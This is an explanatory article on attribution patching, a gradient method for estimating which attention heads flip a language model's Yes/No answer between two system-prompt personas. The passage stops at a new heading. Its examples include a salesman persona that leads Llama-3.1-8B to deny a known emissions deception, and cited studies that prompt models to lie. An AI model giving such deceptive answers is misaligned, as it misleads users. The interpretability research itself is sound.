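# Attribution patching for finding which internal interventions flip a language model's Yes/No answer between two personas

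## Two personas, one Yes/No question, and how the difference is measured

A large language model can give opposite answers to the same question, depending on which character its instructions tell it to play. Attribution patching is a way to find the parts of the model behind the difference. It uses gradients, the derivatives used in training, to estimate for every internal component at once how far the answer would move if a researcher replaced that component's output with a different value. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a neural network carries out. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies attribution patching to two personas and a Yes/No answer, so the evidence comes from related experiments on honest versus lying prompts, True/False statements, and comparisons of numbers.

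### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the way most useful here. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model). Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it.

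Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. What a head $h$ in layer $l$ adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer, the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines which part of $x_j$ the head copies and in what form. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also "feed-forward" layer) works on one position at a time: a matrix, a non-linear function, a second matrix. So if the persona's description stands at the start of a prompt and the answer comes at the end, attention heads are the only components that can carry anything from one to the other. That is a good reason to search the heads first. Any vector that the model computes along the way counts as an activation.

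After the last layer, the model normalises the residual vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For a Yes/No question, the relevant logits are those at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this is the only position with access to the entire prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

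### Setting a persona

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, and distinguishes it from the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) that elicits it. It also cites the view that post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, selects and refines an "Assistant" persona from a broader set. On that view, a chat model with no role instruction still has a persona, so a comparison with "no persona" is a comparison with the Assistant.

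A researcher can set the persona with a system prompt or train it in by fine-tuning. *AI YOU Town* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make the model stay in character better, but it takes far more compute and may degrade general abilities. A system prompt also suits patching better because it leaves the weights unchanged. The two runs then differ only in their activations, and an activation copied from one run goes into the same network that produced it. Fine-tuning a persona creates a second network, where the same vector may have a different effect.

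*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes two personas that give opposite answers to the same question. The user is thinking of buying a Volkswagen, has heard about a rigged emissions test, and asks whether the rigging was an accident not intended to deceive anyone. One system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, and the other makes it a Volkswagen salesman whose job is to make the company sound as appealing as possible. Both prompts ask for yes or no first, and neither tells the model to lie. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered No under the honest prompt, but as the salesman it answered Yes and said it was a software issue. Below, the salesman is persona A and the honest respondent is persona B.

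### The logit difference, the persona gap and the flip

For a persona $p$ and a question $q$, the logit difference is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No at the answer position:

$$\mathrm{LD}_p(q) = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}$$

A positive value means that the model prefers Yes. The persona gap is the difference between the two personas on the same question:

$$G(q) = \mathrm{LD}_A(q) - \mathrm{LD}_B(q)$$

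A flip is an intervention that changes the sign of the logit difference $\mathrm{LD}_p$.

Suppose the salesman's logit difference is +2.1 and the honest respondent's is −1.4, a gap of 3.5. An intervention has to add more than 1.4 (40% of the gap) to flip the honest respondent's No, and subtract more than 2.1 (60%) to flip the salesman's Yes. Closing half the gap therefore flips the honest respondent's answer but not the salesman's. This is easy to miss because many papers report a normalised score, on which 0 means no change, 1 means the output has moved all the way to the other prompt's, and 0.5 may or may not be a flip.

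Each logit is the normalised final residual vector $\hat{x}$ multiplied by one column of the unembedding matrix. Subtract one logit from the other and the shared factor comes out:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \hat{x}\cdot u_{\text{Yes}} - \hat{x}\cdot u_{\text{No}} = \hat{x}\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

The logit difference between Yes and No therefore depends only on how far the final vector extends along a single direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses the same identity and adds that the logit difference equals the difference in log probability, since log-softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. A logit difference of 2 means Yes is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as No.

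The identity also lets us split the logit difference into a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token, because the final residual vector is the sum of what each of these added to it. Ferrando and colleagues show this for logits in general. The normalisation step divides by a quantity computed from the whole vector, so the split is exact only while that divisor stays fixed. Each head's term includes only what the head adds to the answer directly, and leaves out whatever the head changes in later layers.

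### Why not simply use the probability of Yes?

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the candidate measures and put most trust in the logit difference where they disagree. Activation patching is the slower method that attribution patching approximates. It copies an activation from one run into another and reruns the model to see what changed. Their main objection to probability is that it tracks logits exponentially. For example, if only the two answers are counted and a component adds 2 to a logit difference of −6, the probability of Yes rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the component looks negligible. If the logit difference starts at −1, adding 2 raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

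The logit difference between Yes and No is better than accuracy for searching because it registers partial effects. Accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, so a head that contributes a third of the change needed to flip the answer gets no credit until other heads bring the total near the threshold, and then whichever head tips it over gets all the credit. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so heads that only make a one-word reply more likely don't affect it.

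The logit difference can't always distinguish a push towards Yes from damage to the model. A patch that damages the model drives its output towards uniform, which raises the logit difference if the persona strongly preferred No. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. They also grant that discrete measures suit the confirming stage, so that is the stage at which to test whether the answer has flipped.

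### Which spellings count as Yes

A typical vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and versions of both with a leading space, each with its own logit, and reading the wrong ones distorts the measurement. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, audited a benchmark that asks vision-language models whether an object appears in an image. One scoring method compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. Across 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either token; it always wrote the capitalised form with a leading space. On the hardest third of the benchmark, this method turned 924 of the model's 1,644 No answers into Yes and lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.21 to 76.08, although the model's behaviour was the same. Because token IDs differ between models, the list of eight spellings that worked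 for LLaVA-1.5 gave an F1 of zero on two models with other vocabularies, while lists built from each model's own tokenizer worked on all of them.

Researchers then have to merge the spellings into one number, and they do it differently:

- Jayakumar and Thilak take the highest logit in each family, which matches what the model would write if it always picked its top token.
- *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities in each family and takes the logarithm.
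- Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, average the logits over each family of True and False tokens.

The average still corresponds to one fixed direction, the mean of the spellings' unembedding columns. But it gives spellings the model would never write as much weight as the others. If the model always writes the same spelling, as LLaVA did, it is simplest to use that spelling alone. Whichever rule is used, the total probability of all accepted spellings is worth checking. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which asked for HIGH or LOW, found that this total averaged at least 0.999 in every model. If the total is much lower, the logit difference describes an answer the model was not going to give.

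Some personas are more likely than others to open with filler instead of the answer. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about true and false statements and found that it strongly favoured "False" as the first token. When the lie was "True", the model tended to start with filler ("That's simple! Of course...") before answering. They mostly fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, up to "The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be the answer.

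### Building the prompt pairs

The Volkswagen pair is a flawed experiment because its two system prompts share hardly any words and differ in length. The runs therefore differ in much besides the persona, and position 30 in one has no counterpart at position 30 in the other. Copying activations position by position needs prompts of equal token length. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) uses nearly identical system prompts, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student", with sixteen such identities, each a single token long. In some pairs "a" also becomes "an", which leaves the length unchanged. If the prompts can't be made equal in length, a researcher can count back from the end, where both contain the same question, as Campbell and colleagues did with the last 25 positions.

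Tightly controlled persona prompts leave few questions on which the personas disagree, and only those questions are usable, since without opposite answers there is nothing to flip. From about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, Poonia and Jain kept between 71 and 300 per persona pair in their main model, choosing those that the first persona got right and the second got wrong. This left 71 questions for "good" against "sharp" and 272 for "good" against "bad", while 72 and 245 questions went the other way. These personas are about equally accurate, and the model was probably so close to undecided on the remaining questions that a small change would have flipped its answer anyway. Instructed lying separates the answers far better. Campbell and colleagues got accuracies above 95% from their honest prompts and often below 5% from their best lying ones, though the same prompts tended to work poorly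 on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model. Yang and colleagues also filter their data, dropping the trials in which the model ignored its instruction. After such filtering, the results of a patching experiment apply only to the questions that were kept.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) use about the simplest published Yes/No format in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. Their prompts read "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and they compare the logits of " Yes" and " No", each with a leading space. All six models they kept answered at least 98% of 1,000 such prompts correctly. To make a matched pair, they swap the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer without changing the prompt's length. These prompts have no persona. To add one, a researcher would keep the numbers fixed and change a word in front of them, for example "You are a truthful assistant" to "You are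 a lying assistant", after checking that the tokenizer gives both versions the same length and that the model does change its answer. The correct answer should be No for half of the questions, because otherwise a head that pushes towards No on every question will look like a head that produces lies.

All four studies that patched between such prompts used full activation patching, which reruns the model for each replacement, rather than the gradient estimate. Their prompts differed in the persona, an instruction to lie or a pair of swapped numbers. The same set-up can be used unchanged with the gradient estimate. Two runs use the same weights and the same question, but one ends in Yes and the other in No. The aim is to find which activations, if changed, would turn one persona's answer into the other's.

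## How attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation

Attribution patching is a short cut to a quantity that a researcher can also measure exactly. Take one attention head in persona A's run and call its output $a$. In activation patching, the researcher runs the same prompt again, overwrites $a$ with another vector $a'$, lets the later layers compute as usual and reads off the new logit difference. The exact effect of the replacement is

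$$\Delta = \mathrm{LD}(a') - \mathrm{LD}(a)$$

Persona A answers Yes, so a negative $\Delta$ moves the answer towards No, and the answer flips if $\mathrm{LD}(a) + \Delta$ falls below zero.

Replacing the head's output doesn't change anything the model computed earlier, or the other heads in the same layer, which all read the same input. Later layers can change because the residual stream they read now contains a different vector. So $\Delta$ is a total effect, which includes both what the head adds to the logits directly and what changes in later components contribute. *AtP*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), writes the replacement with the "do" operator from causal inference, which marks a value that the experimenter sets.

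Replacing one head's output usually closes only part of the persona gap. Copying the entire residual stream at every position of one layer from persona B's run into persona A's closes all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole prompt, as long as the two prompts have the same length and their positions line up. If the prompts give logit differences of +2.1 and −1.4, the full-layer copy changes the logit difference by 3.5. The copy is also a good test of patching code, because if it doesn't reproduce persona B's logits, there is a bug or the prompts are misaligned.

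Replacing part of the state can move the answer further than replacing all of it, and so by more than the persona gap, if the rest of the state would move the answer back. On a movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction in the final residual vector with an objective that rewards larger effects. Copying only the component along that direction moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as swapping the whole review, depending on the model. So an effect larger than the persona gap doesn't by itself make a component more important than its neighbours.

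### What to put in place of the activation

The formula leaves $a'$ open. Three choices are common, and they answer different questions:

- **Zero.** Does the answer depend on the head adding anything at all?
- **An average of the head's output over many prompts.** Does the answer depend on what the head adds for this prompt, as opposed to what it usually adds?
- **The head's output in persona B's run.** Would the answer change if this one head behaved as it does under persona B?

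The average also depends on which persona's prompts it includes. Averaging over persona A's prompts removes what is specific to the question but keeps the persona. If both personas contribute equally, the average removes the persona as well and sets the head's output about halfway between its typical outputs for the two personas. Readers therefore need to know which prompts were averaged when a paper reports "mean ablation".

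Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, mainly because this controls for everything the two prompts share. In their example, patching between prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, some heads probably help the model recognise a Yes/No question. If their output is the same under both personas, swapping it changes nothing, but zeroing it could ruin the answer. A list of heads from zero ablation is therefore likely to include many that have nothing to do with the persona.

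Replacing an activation with zero can also change the output for reasons other than the lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, separates two effects of a replacement. It can delete information that the model needed, and it can "spoof" the later layers, by making them respond as if to a different prompt or by giving them a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Only the deletion matters for testing whether the model needs a component. Li and Janson therefore use gradient descent to find the constant vector that disturbs the model's predictions least. Any constant deletes the same information, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the excess comes from spoofing.

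Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with a standard task called indirect object identification, where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the zero itself. They also ranked the components by the damage from each method and compared these rankings with the one from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the average and 0.91 for the best constant.

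These figures come from one small model, and they measure how much the predictions change rather than how often an answer flips. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a flip under zero ablation as proof that the head carried the persona.

In a persona swap, one kind of spoofing is intentional, since the researcher wants the later layers to process persona A's prompt as if it were persona B's. The best constant is therefore unsuitable here, because it tests whether the model can do without the head, and a head the model can do without may still be able to flip the answer. The other kind of spoofing remains a risk, because one head has persona B's output while all the others still have persona A's. Heimersheim and Nanda expect a swap to move the model less far from its normal activations than an ablation does.

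### Which persona is the donor?

A persona swap can go in two directions. Patching persona B's activation into persona A's run tests whether Yes becomes No, and patching persona A's activation into persona B's run tests whether No becomes Yes. Much of the literature calls the two directions denoising and noising, because one prompt is "clean" and the other is a corrupted version of it. Neither persona is a corrupted version of the other, so naming the donor run and the recipient run is clearer.

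It is tempting to treat the two directions as mirror images, but they can find different heads. Suppose only two heads matter, with outputs $x$ and $y$ that are both 1 under persona A and both 0 under persona B. If the model says Yes only when both heads call for it, the logit difference might be

$$\mathrm{LD} = -1.4 + 3.5\,xy$$

which gives +2.1 for persona A and −1.4 for persona B. Setting either head to 0 in persona A's run makes the product zero, and the answer flips to No. But setting one head to 1 in persona B's run achieves nothing, because the other head is still at 0.

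Now suppose that either head is enough for a Yes:

$$\mathrm{LD} = -1.4 + 3.5\,(x + y - xy)$$

The two personas have the same logit differences as before, but the patching results are reversed.

| | B's value into A's run | A's value into B's run |
|---|---|---|
| Yes needs both heads | each head alone flips Yes to No | no effect |
| Yes needs only one of them | no effect | each head alone flips No to Yes |

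Heimersheim and Nanda make this argument with AND and OR gates. With two personas, heads that the model needs jointly for a Yes are redundant for a No, because if a Yes requires both heads, either one alone can produce a No. So "joint" and "redundant" describe a set of heads relative to one of the answers, and a researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of the two kinds.

Some models have backup heads, which take over when another head fails. This resembles the "either is enough" toy case, but real heads are less clear-cut. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching then shows only about 30% of the original head's effect, so it can still find the head but makes it look much less important than it is.

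Patching a late component can also mislead, because its activation may already reflect computation in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and one neuron in the following layer, which activates when both words are present. Copying only the neuron's value into a run on random words restores "Prize", because the head had already supplied "Nobel" in the donor run. Similarly, a late head that flips the answer from Yes to No may be carrying a result computed in earlier layers. The flip shows that persona B's answer goes through that head, but not where the persona prompt first made a difference.

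### The estimate

Measuring $\Delta$ exactly takes a new run for every head and every replacement value. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a slope. Hold fixed the prompt and everything the model computed before the head, so that the logit difference depends on $a$ alone, and write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$\mathrm{LD}(a + \delta) = \mathrm{LD}(a) + \nabla_a \mathrm{LD} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

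Here $\nabla_a \mathrm{LD}$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this expansion to study the error. Attribution patching keeps the gradient term and drops the rest:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a \mathrm{LD} \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient has one number for each entry of the activation. If the number is 0.6, raising that entry by a small amount raises the logit difference by 0.6 times as much. Attribution patching multiplies each entry's change from $a$ to $a'$ by that entry's number and adds up the products to get the estimate. This assumes that the gradient at $a$ stays the same all the way to $a'$, which is only roughly true in a real network.

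Attribution patching keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to a vector that the model computed for one particular prompt, rather than with respect to the weights as in training. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, goes through all the later layers. The gradient therefore includes how those layers respond, as far as their response is proportional to the change. This makes $\hat\Delta$ an estimate of the total effect, whereas the split in the previous section credited each head only with what it adds directly to the final residual vector.

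For zero ablation, $a' = 0$ and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -\nabla_a \mathrm{LD} \cdot a$$

or minus gradient times activation. With the minus sign, a positive score means that removing the head raises the logit difference. Some authors leave the sign out, and then a positive score means that the head supports Yes. It's worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing its numbers with anyone else's.

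### A worked example

In a simplified example, a head's output has only two entries. Under persona A, the model answers Yes with a logit difference of +1.2, the head's output is (2, 1), and the gradient is (0.6, −0.2). Raising the first entry therefore moves the model towards Yes, and raising the second moves it slightly towards No.

Zero ablation changes the output by (−2, −1), so the estimate is 0.6 × (−2) + (−0.2) × (−1) = −1.0, which leaves a logit difference of +0.2. The answer is still Yes, but only just. The other two replacements use the same gradient:

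| Replacement | Value $a'$ | Change $a' - a$ | Estimated effect | Predicted logit difference | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | −1.0 | +0.2 | Yes |
| Average over prompts | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.8 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Persona B's value | (−1, 0.5) | (−3, −0.5) | −1.7 | −0.5 | No |

All three rows use the same head, question and gradient, so whether replacing this head's activation flips the answer depends only on the replacement value.

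Replacing the head's output with persona B's value has a larger effect than replacing it with zero because persona B's value reverses the sign of the first entry. On the linear estimate, the head's output contributes +1.0 to the logit difference under persona A. Zeroing it removes only that 1.0, which isn't enough to flip the answer when the model prefers Yes by 1.2, so a researcher who used only zero ablation would have ruled out this head. Persona B's output contributes −0.7, so swapping it in lowers the logit difference by an estimated 1.7, which is enough to flip the answer to No.

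In this example, an error in the estimate could also change whether the answer is predicted to flip. If the exact effect of the swap were 30% smaller than estimated, it would be −1.19 and the answer would stay at Yes. If the exact effect of zeroing the head were 25% larger than estimated, the answer would flip. Either error alone would leave the order of the three replacements unchanged, so researchers mostly use these estimates to decide which heads to look at first, then run a real patch to test whether the answer flips.

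### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method under its present name. For a persona swap with persona A as the recipient, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on persona B's prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on persona A's prompt, save the same outputs and compute the logit difference.
3. Run one backward pass from that logit difference, and save its gradient with respect to every head's output.
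4. For each head, subtract persona A's output from persona B's, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add everything up, over positions as well if the head is to be replaced at all of them.
5. Add each estimate to persona A's logit difference. A head is a candidate if the result has the opposite sign.

Step 4 is simple arithmetic on saved numbers, so it takes almost no compute. It covers all the heads because a single backward pass produces the slopes for every activation in the network.

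An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads. Measuring the exact effect of patching each head takes 1,024 forward passes per question, plus one for the donor and one for the unpatched recipient, for a total of 1,026. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or roughly 250 times less compute. For 200 questions, attribution patching takes the equivalent of about 800 forward passes, compared with 205,200 for the exact method.

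Attribution patching's speed advantage grows as the model is divided into smaller components. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and that the gradient method is about 30,000 times faster. An exact sweep over individual neurons is infeasible because there are so many of them. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

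He calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch every head at every position. One can patch each head at all positions together, then test individual positions only for the heads that have an effect. A thousand forward passes on a short Yes/No prompt take little compute, so someone with one question and an eight-billion-parameter model may as well run the exact sweep. The estimate is useful when there are hundreds of questions, or when the search covers individual positions or neurons.

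Attribution patching also lets us reuse the same gradient to test several replacement values. Zero ablation needs no donor run, and neither does replacement with the average once it has been computed. Testing all three replacements from the example above would triple the compute for the exact sweep but adds almost none to the estimate. Nanda points out that the replacement can be any vector of the right size, and that only the run that supplies the gradient has to be a sensible run of the model.

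The standard way to score a component over many prompt pairs, used by Kramár and colleagues, is to average the absolute values of its estimated effects so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. This is reasonable for finding every component that matters, but it doesn't suit a search for flips because it treats a head that strengthens persona A's Yes like one that weakens it. Predicting a flip requires the signed estimate for each question, since each question starts from a different logit difference.

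### Taking the gradient in the other run

The backward pass can also start from persona B's run, which makes persona B the recipient. The estimate is then persona B's gradient multiplied by the difference in outputs (persona A's minus persona B's). Both forward passes have already been run, so this second direction needs only one more backward pass. If both estimates described the same change, they would be equal in size and opposite in sign, but often they aren't, for two reasons.

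The more important reason is that they estimate the effects of different experiments. In the toy model where Yes needs both heads, the slope with respect to $x$ is $3.5y$. In persona A's run, $y$ is 1, so the estimate for switching $x$ off is −3.5. In persona B's run, $y$ is 0, so the estimate for switching $x$ on is zero. Both estimates are exact because the logit difference in this formula is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed. Their disagreement shows that the head works only together with something else, and averaging the two numbers would hide this.

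The other reason is curvature. Even if everything else stays fixed, the slope at $a'$ may differ from the slope at $a$. Suppose the logit difference were the square of a single number, and the replacement raised that number from 1 to 3. The exact change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope is 2 at the start, which gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, and 6 at the end, which gives 6 × 2 = 12. These estimates are 4 too low and 4 too high, respectively.

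Zhang and Wang's expansion shows why this is typical. The largest term that the estimate leaves out is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$. Taking the gradient at the other state instead changes the slope by about $H\delta$, which shifts the estimate by $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, or twice the error. In their own analysis, Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between the two states. In the example, the slope there is 4, which gives exactly 8. But the halfway state doesn't occur in either run, so getting its gradient takes an extra run for each head, which removes the method's speed advantage.

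How much the choice matters in practice is not well documented, but one recent study used both runs. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that feed particular internal features, such as one for "above", in models that answer questions about images. They compared a normal run with one in which an average replaced the content of the image. They estimated effects on the strength of the feature, not on a Yes/No logit difference, and reported absolute values, which don't show the sign of an effect.

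They describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two gradients. For the three features shown in detail, the two top-three lists share two heads for two of the features and one head for the third. The two gradients therefore point to the same small group of heads, but testing only the top three from one run will probably miss some of the top heads from the other. There is little reason not to compute both, since the second gradient takes only one extra backward pass per question.

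### Where the method came from

Nanda published his post in 2023 but did the work in February and March 2022, while he was at Anthropic. He credits his teammate Chris Olah with suggesting that he look at gradients. Kramár and colleagues trace the first-order expansion behind the method to two papers from 2016 and 2017. Nanda's contribution was applying it to the small, controlled differences between two matched prompts.

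He first compared the estimate with real activation patching on many components of GPT-2 Small, using the same name-completion task as Li and Janson. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and of nearly all layers, but the estimate was bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. His explanation is that a linear estimate works when the change is small relative to the rest of the residual stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream at its position, but replacing the entire stream is the largest change one can make there. Copying a full layer, which should reproduce the whole persona gap, is therefore a test only for exact patching, since the gradient estimate can't be expected to pass it.

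The estimates also recovered the broad outline of the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for this task. Nanda acknowledged that this was thin evidence, since it came from one task in one small model, and he called the project incomplete. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patches. For that purpose, he worried much more about underestimating important heads than about overestimating unimportant ones, because a real patch would quickly reveal an overestimate, but nobody checks a head that the search has ruled out. He also expected the method to work best when the two prompts differ in one key feature, which is another reason to avoid pairs like the two Volkswagen prompts.

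## How the effect of a single attention head is estimated

An attention head computes several vectors at every token position, and a researcher can replace any of them. Which one they replace affects what the resulting score means.

### Inside one head

At each position $i$, the head reads the normalised residual vector $x_i$ and multiplies it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

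$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

Queries and keys determine where the head reads from. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The softmax function then turns the results into the weights $a_{ij}$ from the first section:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

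These weights are the attention pattern. The values contain what the head copies, so the head averages them using the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the average into a vector that the model can add to the residual stream:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = z_i W_O$$

Suppose a head at the answer position gives a weight of 0.7 to the word "lying" in the system prompt. Then the value computed at that word has 70% of the weight in $z$, and the remaining 30% is spread over the rest of the prompt.

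Researchers usually intervene on $z$, the head's output before the output matrix, and Kramár and colleagues use it as the output of each head. One reason is that $z$ is easy to isolate, whereas most software never computes a separate $o$ for each head. It joins the $z$ vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. The vector $z$ is also smaller, with 128 entries in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 4,096 for $o$.

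### The score and the table

The score of a head is the gradient times the change in its output, summed over positions. With persona A as the recipient and persona B as the donor, it is

$$\hat\Delta_h = \sum_i \nabla_{z_i}\mathrm{LD} \cdot \left(z_i^{B} - z_i^{A}\right)$$

where the gradient comes from persona A's run. Using $o$ instead gives exactly the same number. The chain rule says that $\nabla_{z}\mathrm{LD} = \nabla_{o}\mathrm{LD}\, W_O^{\top}$, so

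$$\nabla_{z}\mathrm{LD} \cdot (z^B - z^A) = \nabla_{o}\mathrm{LD} \cdot (z^B - z^A)W_O = \nabla_{o}\mathrm{LD} \cdot (o^B - o^A)$$

In the earlier worked example, the swap changed the head's output $z$ by (−3, −0.5), the gradient was (0.6, −0.2) and the estimate was −1.7. Suppose the output matrix has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The change in $o$ is then (−3, −1, −3.5). If the gradient with respect to $o$ is (0.4, −0.2, 0.2), the chain rule gives the same gradient for $z$, (0.6, −0.2), and the estimate is −1.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −1.7, as before.

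The following pseudocode produces one score for every head on every question:

```
for each question q:
    zB       = head outputs on persona B's prompt    # forward pass
    zA, LD_A = head outputs and logit difference
               on persona A's prompt                 # forward pass
    grad     = gradient of LD_A with respect to zA   # backward pass

    # zA, zB and grad: [layer, position, head, entry]
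    effect[q] = sum over positions and entries of grad * (zB - zA)
    # effect[q]: [layer, head]

    flip[q] = (LD_A + effect[q]) and LD_A have opposite signs

signed_table   = mean over q of effect[q]
absolute_table = mean over q of |effect[q]|
```

Questions can go through the model in batches. The backward pass then starts from the sum of their logit differences. Each question still gets its own gradient, because one question's activations don't affect another's answer.

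Some measures of change can't replace the logit difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the KL divergence from the unpatched output, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the unpatched run is zero and every head gets a score of zero.

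### Reading the table

Suppose persona A's logit difference is +2.1 and the persona gap is 3.5, as before. Three invented entries of the table for one question might be:

| Head | Estimated effect | Share of the persona gap | Predicted logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, head 3 | −0.70 | 20% | +1.40 |
| Layer 17, head 20 | −2.45 | 70% | −0.35 |
| Layer 21, head 6 | +0.35 | −10% | +2.45 |

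A negative effect moves the answer towards persona B's No. The share is minus the effect divided by the gap. Only the second head is predicted to flip the answer by itself. Copying persona B's output into the third head would make the Yes stronger, so that head may be part of the reason persona B's No isn't firmer.

Syed and colleagues checked that the signs of such scores match what heads do. For the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, earlier researchers had identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and "negative name movers", which work against it. Scores for connections leaving the name movers were mostly negative, because corrupting those connections lowers the logit difference, while scores for connections leaving the negative name movers were mostly positive. Scores for several other types of head in the same circuit were centred on zero.

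The shares in a table don't have to add up to 100%. Nanda points out that scores can be added within a layer, where no head reads another's output, but not across layers. If the head in layer 14 causes part of the change in the head in layer 17, both scores include that part, so adding their shares counts it twice.

### Averaging over questions

Suppose a head's effects on four questions are −0.9, −0.7, +0.8 and +0.8. The signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.8, so the head looks irrelevant in one table and important in the other. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

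$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_q \Delta_q\right|}{\sum_q \left|\Delta_q\right|}$$

It is 0 if the head moves the answer the same way on every question and 1 if its effects cancel completely, as they do here. They report that cancellation was common across the 120 prompt pairs in their name-completion task.

With honest and lying personas, some of this cancellation comes from the set-up. If the correct answer is No on half of the questions, the liar says Yes on those and No on the rest. A head that carries the instruction to lie should therefore raise the logit difference on one half and lower it on the other, so its signed average is about zero even though it has the same function on every question. The persona gap changes sign along with the effect, so reversing the sign of the effect wherever the gap is negative removes this cancellation. Any remaining cancellation is more interesting, because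 the head is moving some answers towards the other persona's and others away from it.

Dividing the total effect by the total size of the gaps is also better than averaging each question's share, because a question with a gap of 0.1 could have a share of several hundred per cent and dominate the average.

Neither average distinguishes a head with a small effect on every question from one with a large effect on a few. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name and looked unimportant when their effects were averaged over all the names. A head that flips 5 of 200 answers would look unimportant for the same reason, so I would want the number of predicted flips per head reported next to the two averages.

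### Where in the prompt a head acts

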